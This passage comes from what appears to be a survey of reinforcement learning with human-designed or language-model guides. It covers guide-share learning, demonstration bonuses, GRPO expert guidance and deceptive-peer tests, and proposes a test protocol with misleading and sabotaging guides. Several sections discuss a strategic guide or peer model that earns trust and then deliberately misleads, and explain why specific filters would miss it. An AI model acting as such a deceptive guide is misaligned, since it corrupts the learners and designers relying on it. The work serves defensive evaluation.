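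Residual SAC fails when it needs a larger correction than it can make. Suppose the throttle ranges from −1 to 1, the right setting is 0.9, the guide suggests −0.4, and the correction can be at most 1. The learner can't get past 0.6, however long it trains. Residual SAC scored 3,211 on the aircraft, about a third of the other guided methods' scores. With the good tank controller, the same limit is an advantage. The learner matched the guide from the first evaluation, while other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

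Residual SAC also keeps the guide in the final policy, so a strategic guide could behave well throughout training and then mislead the finished system. With the other four methods, the guide could not do this once the learner acts alone.

The warm-start method can fail when the guide is poor, because its replay buffer starts with records of the guide's behaviour and the learner gets no further help. To test this, the researchers mistuned the controllers before training. On the aircraft, the warm-start method fell to −6,590, compared with −4,745 for EDGE. Both scores are very poor, so the difference mostly shows which method failed worse. The cheetah results are clearer evidence, because the warm-start method lost most of its score and no other guided method had a comparable drop.

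After training, the researchers also added a constant error to the guide's actions or random noise to the learner's observations. On the aircraft, only Residual SAC kept a positive score under these disturbances, although it scored lowest among the guided methods when there were no disturbances.

### From failure modes to a choice of method

Berthelot and colleagues turn these results into a rule for choosing a method:

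| Situation | Recommended | Known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Guide reaches at least 90% of the unguided result, episodes run to full length | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Guide reaches at most 60%, episodes run to full length | IBRL or curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure can end an episode early | Curriculum or EDGE | Residual SAC |
| Guide may be badly tuned during training | Curriculum or EDGE | Warm start |
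| Disturbances after training | Residual SAC | None listed |

To estimate the guide's relative quality, the researchers suggest a pilot run without a guide, about a tenth as long as full training. A designer who cannot do this should assume that the guide is weak. The ratio does not work when the unguided score is negative, as it was on the aircraft. The only evidence for the rule also comes from the four tasks used to derive it, and the researchers present it as something for others to test.

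The rule does not consider the guide's intent. A strategic guide would pass a quality check and count as excellent. For excellent guides, the rule recommends Residual SAC, the only method that never removes the guide.

The study did not test constant-action or misleading guides, and it tested a random guide only in a check on EDGE. The random guide cut the score on the tank task to 185, while nearly all other versions scored 240 to 245. A random guide could keep a good deal of control even though EDGE estimates the value of the guide's action at every step. With the settings used on this task, a guide still acts 35% of the time when its action's estimated value is 1 point lower than that of the learner's action, and single actions often differ in value by less than that.

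### Making the guide's share of control a learned quantity

A method can avoid this difficulty by judging the guide over longer stretches. Affinita and colleagues divide each episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps, and randomly choose whether the guide or the learner controls each one. The guide's share of the blocks starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.7. Training adjusts this share along with the policy, so the designer need not set a schedule.

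The draw ignores the state, so guide and learner start their blocks from the same mix of situations. The method can therefore compare them fairly. The share changes in the direction of

(guide's average advantage − learner's average advantage) − 0.3σ

where both averages are over whole blocks and σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages. The last term is a price for using the guide. If σ is 0.2, the guide's blocks have to bring at least 0.06 more than the learner's, or its share falls. Without a price, a learner that has caught up with its guide would make the difference zero, and the guide would simply stay. This happened on 13 of 25 tasks when the researchers removed the price. Setting it ten times higher made the guide leave after 0.6 million steps on average, often before it had been of much use.

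Once the share reaches zero, the method draws no more guided blocks and training continues as ordinary PPO. This would prevent a strategic guide from regaining a share, but also a good guide that lost its share through an unlucky start.

The researchers tested the method on 25 simulated control tasks and 9 grid worlds, with five runs of 20 million steps per task. The guides were mostly half-trained policies and planners with added errors. Results over all 34 tasks were:

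| Method | Median steps to reach 75% of the best result | Average final result, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 million | 96% |
| Curriculum of Uchendu and colleagues | 5.8 million | 89% |
| Fixed schedules for the share | 6.6 to 8.7 million | 82% to 86% |
| Imitation that fades, as in Schmitt and colleagues | 10.1 million | 79% |
| PPO without a guide | 11.9 million | 67% |

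No fixed schedule worked well on all tasks, which is the main argument for learning the share. But a learned share did worse than a fixed schedule in a grid world with lava, where the guide earned only 15% of the possible return. Learning the share gave a final score of 0.42, compared with 0.64 for a schedule that removed the guide after 2.5 million steps.

To test whether the guide's share depends on its quality, the researchers used a planner that balances a pole on a cart as the guide and gave it increasingly inaccurate masses. With correct masses, the planner's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps. With masses at a tenth of their true values, it reached zero after 2.2 million steps, and the learner still outperformed unguided PPO at the end of training.

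In another test, the guide had to cross a slippery frozen lake and never succeeded, because its plan did not account for slipping and passed too close to the holes. With this guide, the learner reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 28% for the curriculum method and none for unguided PPO. By the regret condition, the guide was no better than an untrained learner, but it was useful because it led along the right route.

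These guides were all trying to solve the task. Affinita and colleagues did not test random, constant-action or misleading guides, and their formula suggests a weakness if rewards are rare. While neither the guide nor the learner finds a reward and the critic predicts none, both advantages and σ are zero. The penalty for using the guide then disappears, and the guide's share of the blocks stays near 0.5. On the frozen lake, this probably gave the guide time to be useful. But a constant-action guide would also keep half of the blocks. The method trains the learner to imitate the guide on those blocks, so the imitation term would be almost the only training signal, and it would teach the learner to repeat the guide's action.

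In a team with a joint reward, the method should work best if the guide controls all the robots during a block.

### Demonstrations in a team

A demonstration is a fixed recording, so its maker cannot change it in response to the learner's trust, and a designer can inspect it before training. But it does not help in situations it does not contain, which in a team include most encounters with other learners.

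Recording a whole team is laborious, and the recordings become much less useful when the team changes. *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses recordings of one agent doing its own part alone. These recordings can conflict. For example, two agents that have to swap places may both take the left-hand path in their recordings, and they collide if each copies its own.

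Their method, PegMARL, adds a bonus to the team's reward for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. It trains two discriminators, which are networks that estimate how likely it is that something came from a demonstration. The behaviour discriminator D₁ looks at a situation and the action taken. The transition discriminator D₂ also looks at what happened next. The agent's reward becomes

team reward − η × D₂ × log(1 − D₁)

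where η sets the size of the bonus. In the grid worlds it was 0.05. If an agent acts as in the demonstration and gets the same result, both values might be 0.9, and the bonus is about 0.10. If a teammate blocks the way, the same action leaves the agent where it was. D₂ might then fall to 0.1, and the bonus to about 0.01. The agent therefore has little reason to keep copying a movement that its teammates make impossible.

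In one grid world, up to four agents had to cross to opposite sides of a lava pond without colliding. In another, one agent had to hold a door open for its teammate. In the harder version, it then had to step out of the way, which no demonstration showed. PegMARL learned both tasks, even from demonstrations that earned about half the optimal reward. Imitation without the team's reward failed, mostly because of collisions around the lava. A version of PegMARL without D₂ learned more slowly as the number of agents grew.

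Yu and colleagues also tested recordings of whole teams in two StarCraft battles. Some came from policies trained together, and others from policies trained in separate teams and combined only for the recording. DM², an earlier method that resembles PegMARL without D₂, needs policies trained together. With the mixed recordings, its win rate in a battle of five marines against six fell to nearly zero. The demonstrators were reasonably competent, winning about 30% of their battles, so the failure came from combining policies from separate teams. PegMARL did about as well with the mixed recordings as with those from teams trained together, and learned only slightly more slowly.

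The tests did not include random or misleading demonstrations, and D₂ would offer little protection against them. D₂ checks whether an action has the same result as in the demonstration, even if that result is bad. If a recording shows an agent driving into a wall, a learner that does the same earns the bonus.

The bonus is small but reliable. Once a learner's behaviour matches the recording, the discriminators cannot distinguish the two, so both values are about 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.017 per step. That adds up to 1.7 over 100 steps, compared with between 9 and 10 for success in the grid worlds. If the team succeeds in fewer than roughly 18% of its attempts, then, ignoring discounting, a learner would get more reward from copying a useless recording than from attempting the task. A designer could avoid this by reducing η during training, as with other imitation terms.

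### Failures for one learner and for teams

Teams probably fail in most of the ways that single learners are known to fail, but few researchers have checked. The failures specific to teams arise from incompatible behaviour or from the joint reward, and much of the evidence for them comes from calculation.

| Failure | Known for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random or wrong advice slows learning | Both | Students with random or worst-action teachers did worse than students without advice; in Pommerman, teams of two recovered slowly from a random guide |
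| The learner outgrows its guide | One learner, likely in teams | The regret ratio of a fixed, imperfect teacher rises as the student improves |
| The guide never reaches good states | One learner, likely in teams | The theory of Uchendu and colleagues requires coverage; they did not test it with harmful guides |
| Blind spot in the critic | One learner | A difference of under 2% on one task and a shorter test on another, by Berthelot and colleagues |
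| Correction too small for a poor guide | One learner | About a third of the other guided methods' score on the aircraft task |
| Poor records from a warm start | One learner | Large loss on the cheetah task with a mistuned guide |
| Imitation holds the learner back | Both | A robot arm that copied its teacher exactly averaged 45% success, against 77% without a teacher; for teams, the five-agent calculation |
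| Demonstrations that do not fit together | Teams only | DM² fell to almost no wins in one StarCraft battle, as Yu and colleagues found |
| The joint reward hides a guide's effect | Teams only | Calculation: about 100 episodes per guide instead of 10 to tell two guides apart |
| A worse joint habit outlasts the guide | Teams only | Calculation for two agents that lose reward when only one cooperates |
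| A guide gains trust and then misleads | Possible for both | Proofs for forecasting with two experts; no test with a pretrained guide in a team |

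## Language models as guides

A language model can guide a learner in two main ways. It can write plans for small control policies, which a program then carries out in the environment, or it can help train another language model that works on the same questions.

### Written plans for a team of vehicles

*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RELED, a method in which the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo guides ten vehicles through simulated traffic in Orlando and Hong Kong. Each vehicle has its own small policy network, which chooses the next road at every junction, and its own reward for saving time and getting closer to its destination.

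1. **Plan.** The language model receives the road map and each vehicle's start, destination and departure time. It writes a short program for each vehicle, using ready-made functions such as one that drives to a given junction by the quickest route.
2. **Run.** The method splits the vehicles at random into two groups. The simulator carries out the plans for one group at a time, while the other group follows its current policies.
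3. **Feedback.** The method identifies the instructions that cost the other group the most reward, and those that differ most from what the vehicle's own policy would do.
4. **Revision.** The language model revises its plans in response. This happens every ten training epochs.

The third step measures difference as ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the vehicle's policy gives to the demonstrated action. This is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The feedback therefore discourages mostly the same actions that an acceptance threshold would block, but a misleading language model could still suggest them. Neither the feedback nor a threshold checks whether a plan is good for the vehicle that follows it.

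Each vehicle then computes one PPO loss from its own experience and one from the demonstrations, with a separate critic for each:

combined loss = α × own loss + (1 − α) × demonstration loss

α = exp(−(share of training completed) × D)

D is the distance between the vehicle's own trajectory and the demonstrated one. Duan and colleagues intend the vehicles to imitate the demonstrations at first and rely on their own experience later. This works if the vehicles learn to drive as demonstrated, because D then falls and α stays high.

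The weight doesn't depend on how good the demonstrations are. Suppose a vehicle has found a better route than a bad demonstration, so D stays at 5. α is 0.08 halfway through training and 0.007 at the end, when the demonstration gets over 99% of the weight. The loss does use the rewards the demonstration earned, and its critic would learn to predict poor results from a consistently bad plan. The demonstrated actions would then have advantages near zero, so the vehicle might not copy them, but it would also learn very little from its own experience.

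Duan and colleagues did not test random, constant-action or misleading demonstrations. Their closest evidence comes from removing or replacing parts of the method. The table gives the average reward in moderate traffic:

| Version | Orlando | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 782 | 1,493 |
| No revision of the plans | 628 | 1,103 |
| Routes from a shortest-path formula instead of a language model | 443 | 1,061 |
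| Equal, fixed weights for the two losses | −76 | 689 |
| No guide | 482 | 865 |

With fixed equal weights, the vehicles did worse in both cities than they did without a guide, although the language model was a reasonably good guide. In Orlando, its plans earned about 685 after 50 revisions, and vehicles trained with the full method outperformed them. The shortest-path routes did not help in Orlando, where the result differed from the unguided one by less than the variation between runs.

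Plans written as code can also fail to run. After 50 revisions, 85% of the plans ran successfully, but only 67% did when the language model had to write whole routes without the ready-made functions. Every vehicle had its own reward, as in Liu and colleagues' merging experiment, so these results provide little evidence about teams with a joint reward.

### Experts that give wrong or empty answers

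When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, an episode is usually one answer to a question. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and a program rewards the answer if the final result is correct.

*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets a 7-billion-parameter model consult three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model while it trains on mathematics. The learner decides when to ask, but at training step s it receives a reply with probability 1/s, which is 10% at step 10 and 1% at step 100. After training, it works without the larger model.

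On three sets of competition problems, the learner averaged 64.1, compared with 59.2 for the same model trained without experts. Most of the gain depended on the advice schedule. A constant rate with the same total amount of advice gave 59.7, and fading the advice faster, at 1/s², gave 59.8. Using copies of the learner's original model as experts gave 58.9, slightly less than training without experts.

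The researchers also tested two kinds of bad expert. One gave answers chosen to be wrong. The other always returned the same message saying it could not help, like a guide that always recommends the same action.

| Replies the model reads | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5 |
| Chosen for wrong answers | 42.8 |
| The same empty message every time | 42.9 |
| Drawn at random from the expert's answers | 49.4 |

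Song and colleagues report a difference of roughly seven points in pass@32 between ordinary and bad replies in the prompt. Pass@32 here is the average score over 32 attempts, not the usual share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. All four results come from the same model before any reinforcement learning with experts, so they don't show what happens to a learner that trains with bad experts.

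Neither bad expert did any harm on average compared with no replies. A model that reads an empty message can still solve the problem itself, whereas a constant-action guide in a control task can use up a whole episode. The "wrong" expert was also wrong on only 53% to 63% of the problems, depending on the set, because the researchers looked for three wrong answers among 32 samples for each problem and drew from all 32 if there were fewer than three.

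An honest expert did much more damage outside its field. The expert, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored only 60.0 on HumanEval, a coding test. The smaller model scored 86.8 alone and 66.5 when given the expert's replies.

### Do group-relative rewards filter out bad guidance?

Many language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares the answers with one another:

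advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely.

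Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add a guide to this method. In some of the answers, the guide influences the choice of tokens, mostly where the learner is uncertain. With rewards of 0 and 1, a guided answer receives

credit = α × max(0, reward − average reward of the unguided answers)

where α falls from 1 to 0 over 120 training steps. A guided answer that fails gets no credit, positive or negative. The researchers therefore argue that the method filters out misleading guidance automatically, and that even a guide that only misleads leaves the learner no worse off than ordinary GRPO.

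This is nearly right for a guide whose answers always fail, but such a guide still wastes attempts. If it takes part in four of eight answers, a learner that succeeds 10% of the time has a 34% chance of finding at least one correct answer on its own, instead of the 57% it would have with all eight attempts.

The argument is weaker if guided answers sometimes succeed. Jiang and colleagues say that the method reinforces guidance only when it improves on the learner's own attempts. But the formula compares each guided answer separately with the learner's average, and it ignores the failures. Suppose the learner succeeds 25% of the time on its own and α is 1:

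| Success rate with the guide | Change from the learner's own rate | Average credit per guided answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −25 points | 0 |
| 10% | −15 points | +0.08 |
| 25% | None | +0.19 |
| 50% | +25 points | +0.38 |

A guide that cuts the success rate from 25% to 10% still gets positive credit. In ordinary GRPO, the four advantages in the example add up to zero, so a bad habit that appears in all four answers gets no net reinforcement. If the habit appears in four guided answers and one succeeds anyway, the success reinforces it by 0.75 and the three failures do nothing to offset that.

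A misled answer can also be marked correct. The guide might introduce a false step from which the learner recovers, or the checking program might accept a wrong result. Either way, the method reinforces the whole answer, including the false step. If it is the only answer marked correct in an ordinary group of four, it gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. With the guided formula, it gets 0.75 if a quarter of the learner's own answers are correct, and 1 if none are. The filter is therefore weakest on questions that the learner can't yet solve, where it most needs a guide.

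The experiments contain a mild example of this. Early in training, the learner picked up its guide's habit of writing "wait", and its answers became longer. Jiang and colleagues consider this habit largely redundant, and it faded as α declined. Overall, the guide helped, raising one model's average over nine tests from 42.8 to 46.7. Jiang and colleagues did not test a deliberately misleading guide.

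### Learning only when the guide's answers agree

Rewards can't filter anything if there are no correct answers to check against. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) uses agreement instead. The guide and learner are the same 4-billion-parameter model, but the guide also sees the document that another model used to write the question.

The guide answers each question eight times. If at least four of the final answers agree, the learner imitates the reasoning that led to them. Otherwise, it skips the question. This rule is called consensus gating.

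On 50 questions held back from training, the learner's accuracy rose from 46% to 62% with the gate. Without the gate, it reached 54%, only four fewer correct answers. On four public mathematics tests, its average rose from 20.2% to 35.4% with the gate and reached 31.1% without it.

The benefit of gating on the public tests depended on how the researchers scored the answers. The figures above use a majority vote among eight answers. When each model gave only one answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, the gated model scored 40.0% and a model trained on all of the guide's reasoning scored 40.3%. Gating seems to have made correct answers more consistent without improving accuracy on single answers. The comparison may understate the effect of gating, because the researchers had already removed questions on which fewer than five of eight answers agreed.

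The gate would work well against a random guide. If the guide picks at random from ten possible answers, at least four of its eight answers will agree on only about 5% of questions. But like other consistency checks, the gate would let through a constant-action guide, as well as a misleading one that repeats the same wrong answer to a question. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared errors. Even with the document, their guide was right only 70% of the time on the training questions.

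### Judging peers by their history

Another option is to consider each guide's past reliability, as learners do when they keep trust values for their peers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that see other models' answers before giving their own. The peers remain available after training, so the study tests whose advice a model follows rather than what it has learned to do alone.

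The first experiment used two peers, one always right and one always wrong. A small model trained to use the peers' final answers solved 73.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained alone. When the peers swapped roles in the test, its accuracy fell only to 62.2%, which suggests that it had made little use of their track records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, which shows that it had largely stopped relying on its own reasoning.

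Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' earlier answers and writes a profile of how reliable each peer is. It then receives the new question, the peers' new answers and its own profile. In one version, training also rewards the model for naming the most reliable peer. This reward raised accuracy in the two-peer test from 73.0% to 81.1%. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

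A harder test used four peers, of which one was always right and three gave deliberately wrong answers. The history covered five earlier questions. The table shows results when peers gave only their final answers:

| Model and test | Alone | With peers, no history | With the history method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B, GPQA | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
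| GPT-5.2, GPQA | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPQA | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The method helped most models, even though three of the four peers were deceptive. The tests were small: MMLU-Pro had 90 questions and GPQA had only 40, so each GPQA question was worth 2.5 percentage points.

The history method fails when a trusted peer changes its behaviour. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash dropped by more than 40% when the historically reliable peer gave a wrong answer and an unreliable one gave the right answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that a reliable peer may later fail or become compromised. A strategic guide could also earn trust and then deliberately give wrong answers, and in these tests it would have needed a good record on only five questions.

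## Testing a guided team with deliberately bad guides

Most of the methods described so far met only one or two kinds of bad guide in their tests. A team that withstands random suggestions may still fail with a guide that misleads it in a few important places. A claim of robustness should therefore say which guides it covers, how much influence they had, and how the team would have done without them. The following procedure checks all three:

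1. Before training, fix the tasks, the number of training steps, a target return and the amount of tuning that each method gets.
2. Train the team without a guide, and measure how well each guide does the task alone.
3. Train the team with each kind of guide in the table below, using the same settings and many random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run).
4. Repeat the tests with bad guides at higher expert rates.
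5. In some runs, remove the guide partway and continue training.
6. Test the finished teams without a guide, and report the worst condition as well as the average.

| Condition | What it can show that the others miss |
|---|---|
| No guide | Whether guidance helps or harms at all |
| Good guide | What the protection costs when nothing is wrong |
| Semi-expert | Whether the team can use partly good advice and then outgrow it |
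| Random | The cost of wasted experience, without a push in any direction |
| Constant-action | Whether the method mistakes consistency for quality |
| Misleading | Whether the team learns to avoid good actions |
| Bad only in critical states | Whether a good average record can hide serious harm |
| Turns bad midway | How quickly the method withdraws trust it has already given |
| Mixture of good and bad | Whether the method can tell guides apart, and how many bad ones it can withstand |

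The test with a good guide is necessary because a method that ignored all advice would pass every test with a bad guide. A team can also beat the unguided baseline and still do worse than its guide. Berthelot and colleagues therefore require a method to outperform both the guide alone and the unguided baseline, wherever either leaves room for improvement.

The effect of a guide that turns bad partway through training depends on when it turns. With the method of Affinita and colleagues, for example, a guide that turns bad after it has lost all control does no harm. The tester should make one guide turn bad when its influence is greatest and another near the end of training, and record how much influence each had when it turned.

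A test that mixes good and misleading guides needs a baseline with only the good ones. Suppose a team reaches the target in 0.4 million steps with four good guides, 0.7 million when a misleading guide joins them, and 1.0 million with no guides. The team with all five guides reaches the target sooner than the team with none, but the misleading guide adds 0.3 million steps to what the team needs with the four good guides alone.

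### Why one test cannot replace another

The best evidence for testing several conditions comes from research on trained teams whose agents malfunction, receive corrupted inputs or start in difficult positions. None of these experiments involved a guide, so they are useful for designing the tests but don't show how a guided team would perform.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in which teams controlled robot hands, small drones, traffic signals or the voltage in a power grid. They trained the teams under normal conditions, then applied 13 kinds of disturbance: six to the agents' observations, six to their actions and one to the environment.

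Teams that coped with disturbed actions did not reliably cope with disturbed observations. Coping with a small disturbance to every agent was also a poor predictor of coping with a large one to a single agent. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports only the weaker claim that robustness correlates less across different kinds of disturbance than within one kind. They also disturbed single agents twice as strongly as whole teams, so disturbance strength may explain part of that difference. A test with guides could avoid this problem by keeping the total number of bad suggestions the same, whether they go to one robot or are spread over the whole team.

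The study also gives a reason to raise the expert rate. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in normal conditions were usually also the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances became stronger. A mild test may therefore measure little more than how well the team normally cooperates. Even a guide that never succeeds should cause only a small delay at the low expert rate used to test Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning, but the delay would be much easier to detect at a rate of 0.5.

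Hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training, had a stronger effect than the choice of learning algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by 35% on average, without any special defence. A researcher who tunes a guided method carefully but leaves the unguided baseline at its default settings could therefore find a large gain that the guides did not cause. Berthelot and colleagues gave every method 30 tuning trials per task.

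The search team trains with two settings that reduced robustness on average. Its agents all use the same network (parameter sharing), and it judges their actions by a weighted sum of prediction errors (generalized advantage estimation). Parameter sharing did help teams of identical agents, so it may suit the search robots. Li and colleagues suspect that generalized advantage estimation works less well when rewards are sparse, as they are in the search task, so a tester should try the search team with and without it.

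### Placing bad advice where it does the most harm

A guide that is bad only in critical states is the hardest kind to build, because the tester has to find those states first. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, solves a similar problem for agents that malfunction. Its training method, MARTA, adds a Switcher, which learns when a malfunction would hurt the team most and which agent it should affect, and an Adversary, which then chooses that agent's actions. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it triggers one only where the expected damage is larger than the penalty.

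In a task where vehicles must cross junctions without colliding, the Switcher learned to place most malfunctions at intersections and at entry and exit points. Teams trained with this timing did much better than teams trained with malfunctions at random moments. This suggests, but does not prove, that well-placed malfunctions also do more damage than random ones.

To adapt the idea, a tester could first train a good unguided team and use its critic to estimate how much return a robot loses by taking the worst action instead of the best one. The learner's own critic would be too unreliable for this early in training. In the search task, turning back at a promising corridor might lose 0.25, while a wrong step in open ground might lose 0.05. The guide would then mislead only in the 5% of steps with the largest losses and give good advice everywhere else. A second guide should give the same number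 of bad suggestions at random moments, so that any difference between the two comes from the timing.

The test guides should also differ from the ones the designer used to tune the method. MARTA did about as well as EIR, an earlier defence against faulty teammates, when the same agent malfunctioned in training and testing, but it did better when any agent could malfunction during the test. Similarly, an acceptance threshold tuned against a guide that always suggests the opposite direction may work less well against one that misleads only at corridors.

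### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to a set return | Training steps until the team reaches the target and stays there | Runs that never reach it, unless the tester reports them separately |
| Final return | Average over the last few tests, with the learner acting alone | Slow learning |
| Worst seed | The slowest run and the run with the lowest final return | Rare failures, if there are few runs |
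| Influence left to the bad guide | Share of steps in which a suggestion changes the learner's action | Bad habits that the learner has already acquired |
| Recovery after removal | Further training steps until the team matches the unguided baseline | Damage from guides that stay longer |

A team's final return may not show harm from earlier in training, because a long run gives the team time to catch up. In the junction task, MARTA raised the final return of teams that used QMIX, a common algorithm for cooperative teams, by 11.1%. However, it lowered the area under the learning curve, which adds up test results over all of training, by 42.1%. Mguni and colleagues attribute this drop to slower learning at first. With a second algorithm, VDN, both measures improved by almost 40%, so the delay doesn't always occur. Each of these results comes from only three runs.

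Reporting only the best policy from a run can also hide harm. If a guide turns bad near the end of training, the best policy will come from before the change. Li and colleagues recommend saving the best policy instead of the last one, which makes sense as a defence, but the results of a late-sabotage test should include both.

Runs that never reach the target cause a similar problem. Suppose eight of ten runs reach it after 0.5 million steps, while the other two are still at zero after 3 million. Averaging only the successful runs makes the guide look excellent, so a tester should report the two failures next to the average.

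Finding such failures takes more runs than many papers use. If a guide ruins one run in five, three runs have a 51% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 14 to bring that chance below 5%. Averaging can also hide these failures. Berthelot and colleagues leave the best and worst quarters of results out of their main scores, so a guide that ruined a fifth of the runs would hardly change them.

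Affinita and colleagues' method already tracks how much influence a guide still has. In Multi-Expert Demonstration Cloning, the expert rate doesn't show how many suggestions the robots reject, so the tester would have to count the suggestions that the robots carry out but would not have chosen themselves.

Li and colleagues distinguish robustness, a team's performance during a disturbance, from resilience, its performance after the disturbance ends, starting from the state it left behind. Their teams no longer learn, so they recover within an episode, but a guided team has to recover through further training. The tester should also compare the guided team with a new team that starts training from scratch when the guide leaves. If the new team would reach the target sooner, the designer should discard the guided policy.

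### Looking for failures in the finished team

A guide may also leave a team with a weakness that appears only from certain starting positions. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such positions in trained teams without disturbing the agents. It defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent takes the action it values most.

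Their method, DisQ, uses the fact that agents with a joint reward should expect about the same return. For each starting state s it calculates

D(s) = sum of |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| over all pairs of agents

where Vᵢ is the highest return that agent i expects from any of its actions. If one agent expects 100 and the other 20, D is 80. DisQ runs an episode only if D is above a threshold, which it sets so that about one starting state in ten qualifies.

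In a task where one agent tells another where to go, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ, combined with a genetic algorithm that searches for difficult starting positions, found 1,008 in 4,444. In a coin-collecting task, the episodes selected by the same combination had a 29% higher average reward than those from random testing, but their failure rate was 25% rather than 8.6%. The selected episodes included more very high and very low rewards, so the average rose even though more episodes failed. The genetic search alone had a similar but smaller effect, so DisQ was not the only cause.

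DisQ misses many failures. In one task with separately trained agents, only 22% of failures showed a large disagreement at the start, and another 60% did so only later in the episode. The method also needs a separate set of action values for each agent, which a PPO team normally doesn't have.

It could also miss the kind of damage a bad guide does. If a guide has taught both agents in the earlier +3/−6 example to avoid action A, both expect a return of 0, so D is also 0 even though the team is missing out on a reward of 3.

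A comparison between guided and unguided teams also needs a common definition of failure. Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% for that particular team under random testing. This definition works for comparing test methods on one team. But if each team had its own threshold, a badly misled team would fail in about 5% of random episodes, as would a good one. The threshold should come from the unguided team's rewards under random testing and apply to all the other teams.

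### When a guide is worth the risk

The results can help a designer decide whether to use a guide of unknown quality. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a team reaches its target after 1.0 million steps without a guide, 0.4 million with a good guide and 2.1 million with a misleading one. If p is the probability that the guide is misleading, the average with guidance, in millions of steps, is

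0.4 × (1 − p) + 2.1 × p = 0.4 + 1.7p

This is below 1.0 if p is less than 0.6/1.7, or about 35%. The tests measure the three step counts but not p, which depends on where the guides come from. If an attacker can choose which teams to mislead, past experience may give a poor estimate of p.

An average is the wrong test if a single failure is very serious. Suppose the team has to be ready after 1.5 million steps, and p is 10%. The average is 0.57 million steps, well under the limit, but one team in ten misses the deadline. If missing it is as bad as 20 million extra training steps, guidance is worthwhile only if p is below 0.6/21.7, or just under 3%.

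The designer can reduce this risk by discarding any guided team that has not reached the target after 0.5 million steps and training a new team without a guide. The total is then 1.5 million steps, which just meets the deadline, and guidance saves steps on average as long as p is below about 55%. In practice, the designer would also unnecessarily discard some slow teams with good guides. The rule also doesn't help against a guide that lets the team reach the target but leaves a hidden weakness.

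In a real search for a radioactive source, saving training steps doesn't make up for failing to find the source, so the designer should set a limit on the probability of failure and ignore the average. To be 95% confident that a guide ruins fewer than 1% of training runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, or 6 billion steps at 20 million steps per run. Searching for difficult starting positions finds failures in far fewer episodes, but it can't replace these runs because it doesn't measure the failure rate in normal use.
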